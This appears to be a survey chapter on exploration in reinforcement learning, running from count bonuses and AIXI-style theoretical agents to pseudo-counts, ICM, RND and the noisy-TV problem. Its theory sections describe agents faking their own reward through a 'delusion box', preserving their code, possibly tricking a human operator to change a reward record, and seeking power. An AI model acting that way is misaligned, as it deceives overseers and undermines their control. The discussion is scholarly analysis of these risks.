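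All these theorems assume that the environment stays the same. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, also considered environments that change. His Dyna-Q agent learns a model of the environment and updates its values from both real actions and actions it simulates between them. But the model can go out of date without the agent noticing. Course slides from Tulane University describe a maze in which a shortcut opens and a Dyna-Q agent never switches to it. The agent has no reason to revisit a place where its model still shows a wall.

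Dyna-Q+ gives each action a bonus that grows with the time since the agent last tried it. The bonus is usually κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the last try and κ is a small constant. The agent adds this bonus to the rewards in its simulated experience, so it can plan a route to a part of the maze it hasn't checked recently.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which seems worth 0.5 less, and κ is 0.01. The bonus for the worse action reaches 0.5 after 2,500 steps without trying it, so the agent tries it about once every 2,500 steps for as long as it runs. It loses 0.5 in reward each time, an average of about 0.0002 per step.

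UCB1 also returns to neglected arms, because ln n keeps growing, but less and less often. With a gap of 0.2 between two arms, an agent that has made a million pulls makes about 20,000 more before it tries the worse arm again, and after 100 million pulls it makes about two million more. This is sensible if the arms never change, but if the worse arm improves, the agent may take a very long time to find out.

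A permanent bonus is therefore the right design when the environment can change in ways the agent discovers only by trying things, the agent will run long enough to benefit, and a wasted check does little harm. A delivery robot that occasionally retries a corridor it once found blocked meets all three conditions. In a fixed environment, the checks eventually teach the agent nothing and keep it from the best policy, as Caron and colleagues warned of persistent bonuses in general. Where a wrong action can destroy the robot, even a rare check may be too dangerous.

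### When almost every state is new

Counting works only if the agent returns to the same states. A screen of 100 pixels that are each black or white can show 2¹⁰⁰ different images, about 10³⁰, and real video has far more. An agent that treats each image as a separate state will see most of them once or never. Nearly every count is 0 or 1, so the bonuses are nearly equal and don't help the agent choose where to explore. If the screen includes a running clock, the agent can collect the full bonus by standing still, because each new time on the clock creates a new state.

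The proofs don't help here, because their bounds grow with the number of states, and faster computation doesn't help either. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2006) reduces the computation needed to repeatedly solve the agent's model, which had kept R-max and MBIE out of large problems, and loses little of the theoretical guarantee. But its agents still depend on counts of separate states, and an agent can't tell from a count of 1 whether a new image shows an unexplored room or the same room a second later.

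The agent needs a way to recognise that two states are alike. An engineer can group them by hand, for example by the room the agent is in. But a grouping that ignores whether the agent is carrying a key will make a locked door look fully explored before the agent can open it. Pseudo-counts, introduced in 2016, instead use a learned model of the images the agent has seen to estimate how familiar an image is.

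## 2005–2025: theoretical agents that want only knowledge or control

Counting fails in large environments because the agent almost never returns to the same state. Some theorists avoid the problem by imagining an agent with unlimited computation, which needs no list of states. *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration of such agents, explains that these theorists ask what rational behaviour would look like if the agent also assumed very little about its environment. Nobody can build these agents, but they are useful to study because they pursue their goals perfectly, so any strange behaviour comes from the goal and not from a bad approximation.

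### Weighing every possible program

In this setting, an environment is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The agent starts by giving every such program q the weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards any program whose output doesn't match what it observes. The probability ρ(h) of a history h is the total weight of the programs consistent with it. Suppose only three programs remain, with lengths of 3, 4 and 5 bits. The shortest has 4/7 of the remaining weight. If the next observation rules it out, the other two have 2/3 and 1/3.

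AIXI, which Marcus Hutter set out in a 2005 book, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under these weights. It is the Bayes-optimal agent of the previous section, with programs in place of slot machines. Like that agent, it explores only to gain reward, so it can stop exploring while it is still uncertain about its environment.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show this with a smaller set of hypotheses. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1, trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries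 action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that action 1 will ever give one falls to 1/103. Trying again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so a Bayes-optimal agent never does.

### Agents whose only goal is information

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher and no external reward. Its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define its utility as

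u(h) = −ρ(h)

which rises as observations rule out more of the possible programs. Only the utility a fixed number of steps ahead counts, so the agent will put up with a dull stretch that leads to a decisive experiment.

The closely related entropy-seeking agent maximises expected surprise, −log ρ(h). If every possible environment is deterministic, surprise equals information gain. For example, if an observation is consistent with programs that have a quarter of the total weight, its surprise is 2 bits. The weight of each remaining program quadruples, so the information gain is also 2 bits.

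This changes when environments can be random. On average,

expected surprise = expected information gain + Σ w(ν) H(ν)

where w(ν) is the weight of environment ν, and H(ν) is the entropy of the next observation if ν is the true environment. The last term is aleatoric uncertainty, which never runs out. An agent paid for surprise therefore has a reason to keep tossing the fair coin from the first section forever, and an agent paid for information gain has no reason to toss it at all. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the entropy-seeking agent's problem in the same way: noise distracts it from working out which environment it is in.

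In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined an agent whose utility is expected information gain alone, which is essentially Lindley's measure applied to environments. They showed that this agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn.

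### Agents that could fake their own observations

Ring and Orseau also asked in 2011 what various ideal agents would do if they could alter their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment. The agent can program the box to replace the observations that pass through it, as a robot might tape a photograph over its camera.

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it starts using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. A goal-seeking agent, which wants a particular series of observations as soon as possible, has the box produce that series whenever this is quicker than achieving the goal. A prediction-seeking agent has the box show the same observation at every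 step, so that its predictions are always correct.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box. It wrote the box's program, so it learns nothing new from the output, and while the box is on, it learns nothing about the world behind it. Orseau told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating the environment, as it can with reward. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but he was not sure.

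Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and they claim only that the knowledge-seeker won't use the box consistently. They also assume that all environments are deterministic. If the box could generate true randomness, an agent rewarded for surprise, but not one rewarded for information gain, would have the same reason to use it as to toss the fair coin.

Agents with other goals may also resist the delusion box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility on the agent's model of the environment. An agent that wants the lamps in its model to be lit gains nothing from a false image of lit lamps, if it knows the image is false. This approach requires an accurate model, but an agent with an inaccurate one will make simpler mistakes anyway.

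Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a special case, the reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, since the box supplies full reward for as long as the agent survives. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, because it can't choose experiments otherwise, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. Their argument suggests that this agent would study the real world instead of deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau also conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, which goes well beyond what the argument supports, because the agent's utility doesn't account for what its experiments do to the world.

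### Why exploring everything is fatal

Cohen and colleagues study agents that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected reward and the best it could get from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. As with Strehl and Littman's guarantee, an agent stuck in an inescapable trap still meets this standard. AIXI does not, because it may give up on an action that would later have brought reward.

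They also assume "No Heaven", which means that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that had found such a course could safely stop exploring. Under these assumptions, they prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that after some point the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

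The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button ten times with no benefit. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh press and then gives maximum reward forever. If the agent never presses the button again, its experience is the same in both environments, and in the imaginary one it never gets that reward. That would break the guarantee, which covers every computable environment. So the agent must press the button an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth.

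The argument applies to computable plans of any length, started in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue.

The agent can avoid destruction only if the means of destroying it disappear. A chess program normally has no such means available. An agent that acts in the physical world would have to lose access to almost everything, since, as Cohen and colleagues point out, even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves. The theorem covers any event, so it also applies to harm the agent might do to others, such as starting a fire in a laboratory.

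Two of the agents that are doomed under the result, BayesExp and Inq, explore by acting for a while as information-seekers. This is consistent with the finding that an information-seeking agent avoids traps, because the agent has reason to avoid something it believes to be a trap but may have to try an unfamiliar action to find out whether it is one.

The theorem describes what happens over unlimited time to an agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It doesn't apply to a robot with a fixed rule against driving off ledges, because no hypothesis about a reward at the bottom will make the robot try. The robot also loses the guarantee, but that seems worthwhile where mistakes are irreversible. Cohen and colleagues likewise call AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable.

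Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that this simplification is dangerous. An algorithm that wrongly assumes Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that wrongly assumes it can recover from every mistake may fail catastrophically.

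### Letting a mentor explore

A year earlier, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, had already designed an agent that leaves exploration to a human. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. In each episode, BoMAI either maximises its reward for that episode or lets a human mentor choose all the actions. The probability that it calls on the mentor is

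p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 3 bits gives a 0.3 probability of exploring, and an expected gain of 10 bits or more makes exploring certain. The gain includes information about both the environment and how the human mentor acts. When the agent explores, the mentor chooses its actions.

BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only finite information, and the probability that it calls on the mentor shrinks to zero. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI's reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get. They assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, so BoMAI, like AIXI, is impossible to build.

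BoMAI is also designed to have no reason to seek power. It runs in a sealed room with an operator, and opening the door ends the episode, so any influence it gained outside would come too late to raise the reward it is maximising. However, the agent might come to believe that tricking the operator could later alter the computer's record of that reward. To exclude this, BoMAI penalises models for using memory, and the proof assumes that accurate models in which the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world need more memory than the true model. The evidence for this assumption is thin, consisting mainly of a finding that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.

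The 2020 paper develops the mentor idea into an agent called Mentee, which doesn't need separate episodes. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version on a 10-by-10 grid with randomly placed traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps.

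This is an easy case because the mentor knows every trap. In complicated settings, experts may avoid dangerous actions only because they have never thought of them, and the agent learns little about actions its mentor never takes. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee is safe only while exploring. When it is maximising reward, it can still take a disastrous action because it has generalised badly from what it has seen.

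### Wanting control

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a goal that rewards an agent for what it is able to do. They called it empowerment. For a sequence of n actions a, chosen in advance, and the observation o that follows the last of them, it is

E = max I(a; o), where I(a; o) = H(a) − H(a | o)

I(a; o) is the mutual information between actions and outcome, which is how much observing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the actions. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action sequences.

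In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. For example, a robot on a grid might be able to stay still or move one square in any of four directions, and observe its own position. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, for 1.6 bits, and in a locked cell it has only one outcome, for zero bits. Noise lowers empowerment, so a switch that sets a lamp correctly 90 percent of the time gives 0.53 bits instead of 1.

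An agent that wants knowledge can prefer very different situations from one that wants control. In an observatory, an agent can learn a great deal about the stars but cannot affect them, so they offer information gain without empowerment. In a control room where it already understands every switch, the agent has high empowerment but nothing to learn. Information gain also runs out as the agent learns, while empowerment lasts as long as the switches work.

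In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct an environment in which every policy that maximises long-run empowerment keeps a responsive display and passes up the only chance to learn whether an alarm will ever ring. In practice, knowledge and control often go together because each is a means to the other. An agent may have to open a door to see what is behind it, and it can't use a switch deliberately until it knows what the switch does.

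### Does the ideal agent seek power for its own sake?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an ideal agent seeks power partly out of an intrinsic drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, even when power doesn't immediately increase its reward. If so, AIXI would have this drive without an added exploration bonus.

Their starting point is Self-AIXI, a 2023 design by Elliot Catt and colleagues that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Hayashi and Takahashi write its rule as choosing the action a with the highest value of

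Q(a) − λ ln(π*(a) / ζ(a))

Q(a) is the estimated value of the action, ζ(a) is the agent's forecast of the probability that it will take it, and π*(a) is the probability under the optimal policy. They then identify the divergence between π* and ζ with part of a formula for empowerment:

variational empowerment = I(a; o) − divergence of ζ from π*

As Self-AIXI learns, the divergence falls to zero. "Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment" concludes that variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, and that AIXI, which Self-AIXI comes to match, therefore maximises empowerment.

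The proven result is that Self-AIXI's expected reward, judged by its own beliefs, approaches the best achievable. Hayashi and Takahashi write "we prove" in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they credit this result to Catt and colleagues. Hayashi and Takahashi added the λ term themselves, and the original design has λ = 0. They describe λ as positive in one place and negative in another. With a positive λ, the rule penalises exactly those actions that the optimal policy takes more often than the agent expects to.

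The link to empowerment is a doubtful interpretation. The usual variational formula uses an approximate model to estimate which actions led to an outcome, whereas Self-AIXI's ζ predicts an action from what came before it. Hayashi and Takahashi treat the two as the same.

Even if one accepts this, a divergence of zero means only that the agent predicts its own actions correctly. It does not change I(a; o), which can be small. An agent whose best policy is to sit in a locked cell can predict itself perfectly while controlling nothing. If AIXI has a single best action, it takes that action with certainty, so the mutual information between its next action and the outcome is zero however many alternatives it had. Empowerment proper depends on those alternatives, and the derivation does not show that AIXI tries to increase their number.

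They also argue that AIXI's planning includes a drive to reduce uncertainty, because they can rewrite its objective in terms of active inference, a theory in which agents act to minimise a quantity called free energy. But in Cohen and colleagues' example, a Bayes-optimal agent leaves a question open forever because the answer is no longer worth the reward it would give up to find it. An agent that valued the answer for its own sake would try action 1 again.

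Hayashi and Takahashi's case for power-seeking itself is a verbal example. An agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, and both offer the same short-term reward. They say that an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the region with more control. The preference for more control is true almost by definition for an agent rewarded for empowerment. But AIXI also counts later rewards, so it too may prefer the region with more options, purely as a means to reward.

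The example also doesn't distinguish between wanting to reduce uncertainty and wanting to keep options open, which can conflict. Suppose an agent can enter an unknown room, but the door will lock behind it. Going in would reduce the agent's uncertainty but could also limit its options.

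## 2016–2018: exploration bonuses in deep reinforcement learning

By 2015, deep reinforcement learning agents, which use a neural network in place of a table of states, could learn many Atari games from screen images. The best known, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), learned to estimate the value of each action but still explored by epsilon-greedy, since ordinary visit counts are of little use with screen images.

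### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration because agents that did well on other Atari games scored almost nothing on it. The first level is a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps. In the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature and pick up a key, which earns the first points. The player then has to go back and open one of two doors. Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

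In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues ran two standard agents on the game. After 200 million frames, DQN averaged 0.02 points. A3C, a 2016 algorithm that trains on several copies of a game at once, averaged 0.06. The average human score is 4,753.

Exploration was only part of the difficulty. Burda and colleagues point out that by 2018 several agents reliably scored about 2,500 without any special exploration method. An agent of that generation with a bonus therefore had to score above 2,500, not just above zero, to show that the bonus helped.

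### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues wanted a count that would treat similar images as partly the same. They used a density model, which learns from the images so far how probable any given image is. The training system notes the probability ρ of an image before the model learns from it, and the probability ρ′ of the same image afterward. If the model were an ordinary table of frequencies that had recorded the image N̂ times in n̂ steps, these would be

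ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model assigns an image a probability ρ of 0.01. If seeing the image once more raises ρ to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1. If ρ rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, because an image that barely changes the model must already be familiar.

The bonus is 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is Strehl and Littman's β/√n with a pseudo-count, N̂, in place of the real count, n. The agent receives 0.5 for a completely new frame, 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 99. At each step, the system computes the bonus, updates the density model and adds the bonus to the game's reward. The crude density model shrinks each frame to 42 by 42 grey pixels, predicts each pixel from up to four of its neighbours and multiplies the probabilities.

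After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, a version of DQN with this bonus had visited 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had visited two. Its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, then the highest reported, and one run consistently reached 6,600. Bellemare and colleagues also trained the agent partly on the total reward it went on to receive, and without this change its performance quickly deteriorated.

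Results on other games were mixed. Of 60 games, A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50 percent on 15 without the bonus and on 10 with it. But in a comparison of DQN, A3C and A3C with the bonus, plain A3C had the highest score on 26 games and A3C with the bonus on 24. In games where random actions already find plenty of reward, a bonus may only distract the agent.

Pseudo-counts measure novelty, but Bellemare and colleagues also connect them to information gain. They prove that when the density model is a Bayesian mixture of simpler models, the information gained from an image with pseudo-count N̂ is at most 1/N̂ and at most 1/√N̂. A bonus of 1/√N̂ is therefore at least as large as the information gain. However, this information is only about which images are common. The density model does not use the agent's actions or the order of the images, so it contains no knowledge of how the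 environment works.

The method also departs from the theory of counting, because Strehl and Littman's guarantee requires a count for each action in each state and the pseudo-count covers only the image. Pseudo-counts can also be far from the real counts. In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, they correctly started near zero for the first crossing and grew with later ones, but they stayed at a fraction of the true number. The follow-up paper *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) sets out conditions for the density model, including that seeing an image must never lower its probability and that the model must learn more slowly over time.

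### VIME

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, reward information gain about how the environment works. VIME stands for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration. The agent has a Bayesian neural network that predicts the next state. An ordinary network stores one number for each of its weights, whereas this one stores a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a small σ means that the network is nearly certain of the weight. The total reward is

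r′ = r + η D[q(θ; φ′) ‖ q(θ; φ)]

where r is the extrinsic reward, η sets the weight of the bonus and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distribution q represents the agent's beliefs about the weights θ. φ stands for all the means and standard deviations before the observation, and φ′ for the same numbers afterward.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts, and the system stores each state, action and next state.
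2. For each of these transitions, the system works out how the beliefs would change if the network learned from that transition alone, and measures the divergence.
3. It divides the result by the median divergence from recent attempts, multiplies it by η and adds it to the extrinsic reward.
4. It trains the network on a random sample of stored transitions, and the policy on the total rewards.

Representing the beliefs exactly would require tracking how every weight depends on every other, so VIME treats the weights as independent. It also takes only a single approximate step toward the new beliefs. Each mean then contributes to the bonus in proportion to σ²g², where σ is the standard deviation of the belief about that weight and g is the gradient of the observation's loss with respect to the mean. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the same gradient contributes a hundredth as much. A prediction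 error therefore adds little to the bonus once there is little uncertainty about the weights, as information gain should.

Dividing by the median partly undoes this. If two places yield divergences of 0.02 and 0.01 early in training, when the median is 0.01, their bonuses are 2η and η. If all three numbers later fall by a factor of 100, the bonuses stay the same, even though the true information gain is 100 times smaller. Houthooft and colleagues argue that only the differences between places matter, and that these disappear once the network has learned everything. Until then, the agent can receive the same bonus for learning much less.

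"VIME: Variational Information Maximizing Exploration" tested its method on simulated control tasks rather than Atari games. In one, a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and is rewarded only when it escapes. In another, a two-legged "cheetah" earns nothing until it has moved five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents rewarded for the Bayesian network's prediction error also did badly. VIME succeeded in most cases. This is good evidence that rewarding information gain can work where rewarding prediction error fails, although the tasks were small, with states of 3 to 33 numbers and Bayesian networks of at most two layers of 64 units.

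Counting remained competitive even here. One method gives similar states the same short code, a step called hashing, and counts how often each code occurs. According to *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), it matched VIME on the car task, did worse on the cheetah task and did better on a harder task in which a swimming robot gathers objects.

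### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

An agent that tries to predict every pixel of the next image will keep mispredicting leaves moving in the wind. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue that an agent should predict only what its actions can affect or what can affect it. In the paper's Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), an encoder turns each image s into a list of 288 numbers, the features φ(s), which two models then use.

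The inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training it also adjusts the encoder, which learns to keep whatever reveals the action. The walls shift when the agent turns left, so the features represent the walls. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so the features have no reason to represent them. The forward model receives the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). The intrinsic reward is its error:

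r_int = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

After each batch of play, the system adjusts both models to reduce their errors and the policy to increase its total reward.

ICM measures surprise only about the encoder's features. These keep changing during training, so the size of the bonus depends partly on what the encoder represents at the time. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover things that affect the agent but that it can't control, such as a car driven by someone else, but the inverse model doesn't guarantee this. If the car gives no clue to the agent's last action, nothing in the training makes the encoder represent it.

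The main test of ICM was a maze of nine rooms in the 3D game Doom, with a single reward for finding a vest. From a starting point 270 steps away, A3C alone never learned to find the vest, while A3C with ICM found it every time. ICM still succeeded every time when white noise covered 40 percent of the image, but a version that predicted pixels did much worse. From 350 steps away, ICM succeeded in 66 percent of runs, while A3C alone and the pixel-predicting version always failed. Each method had only three runs. VIME scored 46 percent from the nearer starting point, but that result comes from another group's experiments with a different learning algorithm, so it is weak evidence of how the two bonuses compare.

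Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It got no further because it had to cross a pit, which takes a precise series of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that falls in never sees the other side, so it gets no bonus for coming close.

### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

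Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) then trained agents without any extrinsic reward on a much larger scale in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two robot simulations, two mazes and a version of Pong in which the agent played both sides. The intrinsic reward was the error in predicting features of the next image, as in ICM. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents.

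They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that earned 1 point for every step it survived would learn to keep hitting the ball and so get a high score. In the study, the agent's predicted future rewards continued past its death, as if returning to the start of the game were an ordinary step.

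The study compared four ways of representing the images. Raw pixels did badly everywhere, and features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, were somewhat unstable. Features from an inverse model beat random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. The fourth method used a network with fixed random weights and beat random play in 70 percent. Random features worked about as well because they stay the same throughout training and Atari images are simple. The inverse model's features seemed to carry over better to new Mario levels.

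An agent trained only on a curiosity reward, using 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros., reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curiosity-driven agents played both sides of Pong, rallies grew so long that they broke the Atari emulator. Neither agent had a reason to win a point, since a longer rally gave both more to predict.

Burda and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores. One is that game designers lead players from familiar scenes to new ones and award points for progress, so an agent that seeks novelty often earns points too. The other is that dying sends the player back to the beginning, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, a curious agent has reason to keep the ball in play because each hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, while losing the last life restores the original wall. Each hit also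 earns points.

Both explanations are plausible, and removing the game-over signal rules out the simplest alternative, that the agents had learned to avoid the signal itself. But the study did not test either explanation directly, for instance by changing a game so that death led somewhere new. If the second explanation is right, a curious agent should seek death in such a game. Beating random play is also a low standard, and in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. The results show that curiosity often leads to higher scores in games made for people, but they give little reason to expect the same in an environment that nobody designed to be explored.

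In one of the mazes, the researchers added a television whose channel the agent could change at random, and it slowed learning drastically.

### Random network distillation

The success of random features suggested a simpler bonus, which Burda and colleagues introduced two months later. Random network distillation (RND) does not predict what happens next. A target network f with random, fixed weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor f̂, learns to produce the same numbers from the same image. The bonus for reaching state s′ is

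r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target's output is meaningless, but the predictor copies it more accurately for images similar to those it has trained on. In a test with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor mostly on zeros and added varying numbers of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as it trained on more examples, much as a count-based bonus would.

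The main experiments ran 128 copies of the game in parallel. After every 128 steps in each copy, the system computed the bonuses, scaled them to a consistent size and updated the policy with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. It trained the predictor on only a quarter of the images so that the bonuses wouldn't fade too quickly.

The system estimated future game rewards and future bonuses separately and added the two estimates. The estimate of game rewards stopped at the end of the current game, since otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward, die and repeat. The estimate of bonuses continued into the next game, so a risky jump toward a secret room could still be worth trying. The discount factor was 0.999 for game rewards and 0.99 for bonuses, which means that a game reward 300 steps away kept 74 percent of its value, while a bonus at the same distance kept 5 percent.

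RND's bonus is a prediction error, but it measures novelty because it depends only on the image, not on the state or action that led to it. The target network always gives the same output for the same image, so randomness in what happens next cannot make its output unpredictable. Burda and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the error also estimates epistemic uncertainty, but only about a function that is always zero. The bonus therefore indicates how unfamiliar an image is rather than how much the agent could learn from it.

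The prediction error isn't guaranteed to fall at the rate that theory requires of a count-based bonus. A predictor that learned to copy the target perfectly on every possible image would give no bonus for places the agent had never seen. The digit test suggests that ordinary training doesn't produce such a predictor, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes a milder version of the problem, in which the predictor generalises so well over time that the bonus disappears. The bonus also depends on how the random network is initialised. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make it more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution.

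Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games that are hard to explore, with about 2 billion frames of experience for each:

| Game | PPO without a bonus | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
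| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) describes its agent as the first known to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Pseudo-counts had reached 3,439 with about a twentieth as much experience, so the comparison with PPO without the bonus is a better measure of what the bonus added. An otherwise identical agent whose bonus came from errors in predicting the next image's features scored only 400. With RND's bonus and no game reward, agents found more than half the rooms.

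Go-Explore and Agent57 later beat RND's score on Montezuma's Revenge, and *BYOL-Explore* (2022) reports better results than RND and ICM on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore.

The RND agent's behaviour also suggests that curiosity does not always keep an agent out of danger. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments continue to earn a bonus because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

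The agent rarely finished the first level, because doing so takes planning that the bonus does not encourage. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once, and the last room is behind two doors. The player therefore has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening those doors gives the agent points and new rooms immediately, while the bonus for saving the keys comes much later and is too small to make up the difference.

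## 2018–2026: the noisy-TV problem and attempts to solve it

Burda and colleagues did not see randomness trap their curious agents in any game they tried, so they built an environment where it would. They started with a 3D maze of nine rooms. The only reward, worth 1, was in the room farthest from the start. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. Agents without a bonus never found the reward, while agents with a bonus for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

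The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random features and the inverse-model features that ICM uses, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

ICM's features can ignore leaves moving in the wind, but not this television, whose channel the agent can change. A new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent has changed the channel, so training encourages the encoder to represent the screen. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, acknowledge that these features fail when the agent itself is the source of the noise.

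A better model would not help, because a television with eight equally likely channels brings 3 bits of surprise at every press of the remote. Burda and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise in an environment that isn't truly random, if the model is too simple or the agent sees too little of its surroundings. Pathak and colleagues imagine a robot arm that keeps playing with a bunch of keys because it can never predict where each key will end up.

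### How a small bonus outweighs the task

Suppose that the television earns the agent an intrinsic reward of 0.02 per step, after multiplication by β, and that the discount factor is 0.99. Watching forever is then worth

0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

This is twice the value of a single task reward of 1 collected immediately. If the goal is 100 steps away, discounting cuts the reward's value to 0.37. Even if the agent could return to the television the moment it reached the goal, it would lose more than it gained, because it would miss 1.27 in television bonus during the walk. With these numbers, and no bonus along the way, the trip is worthwhile only if the goal is within 40 steps.

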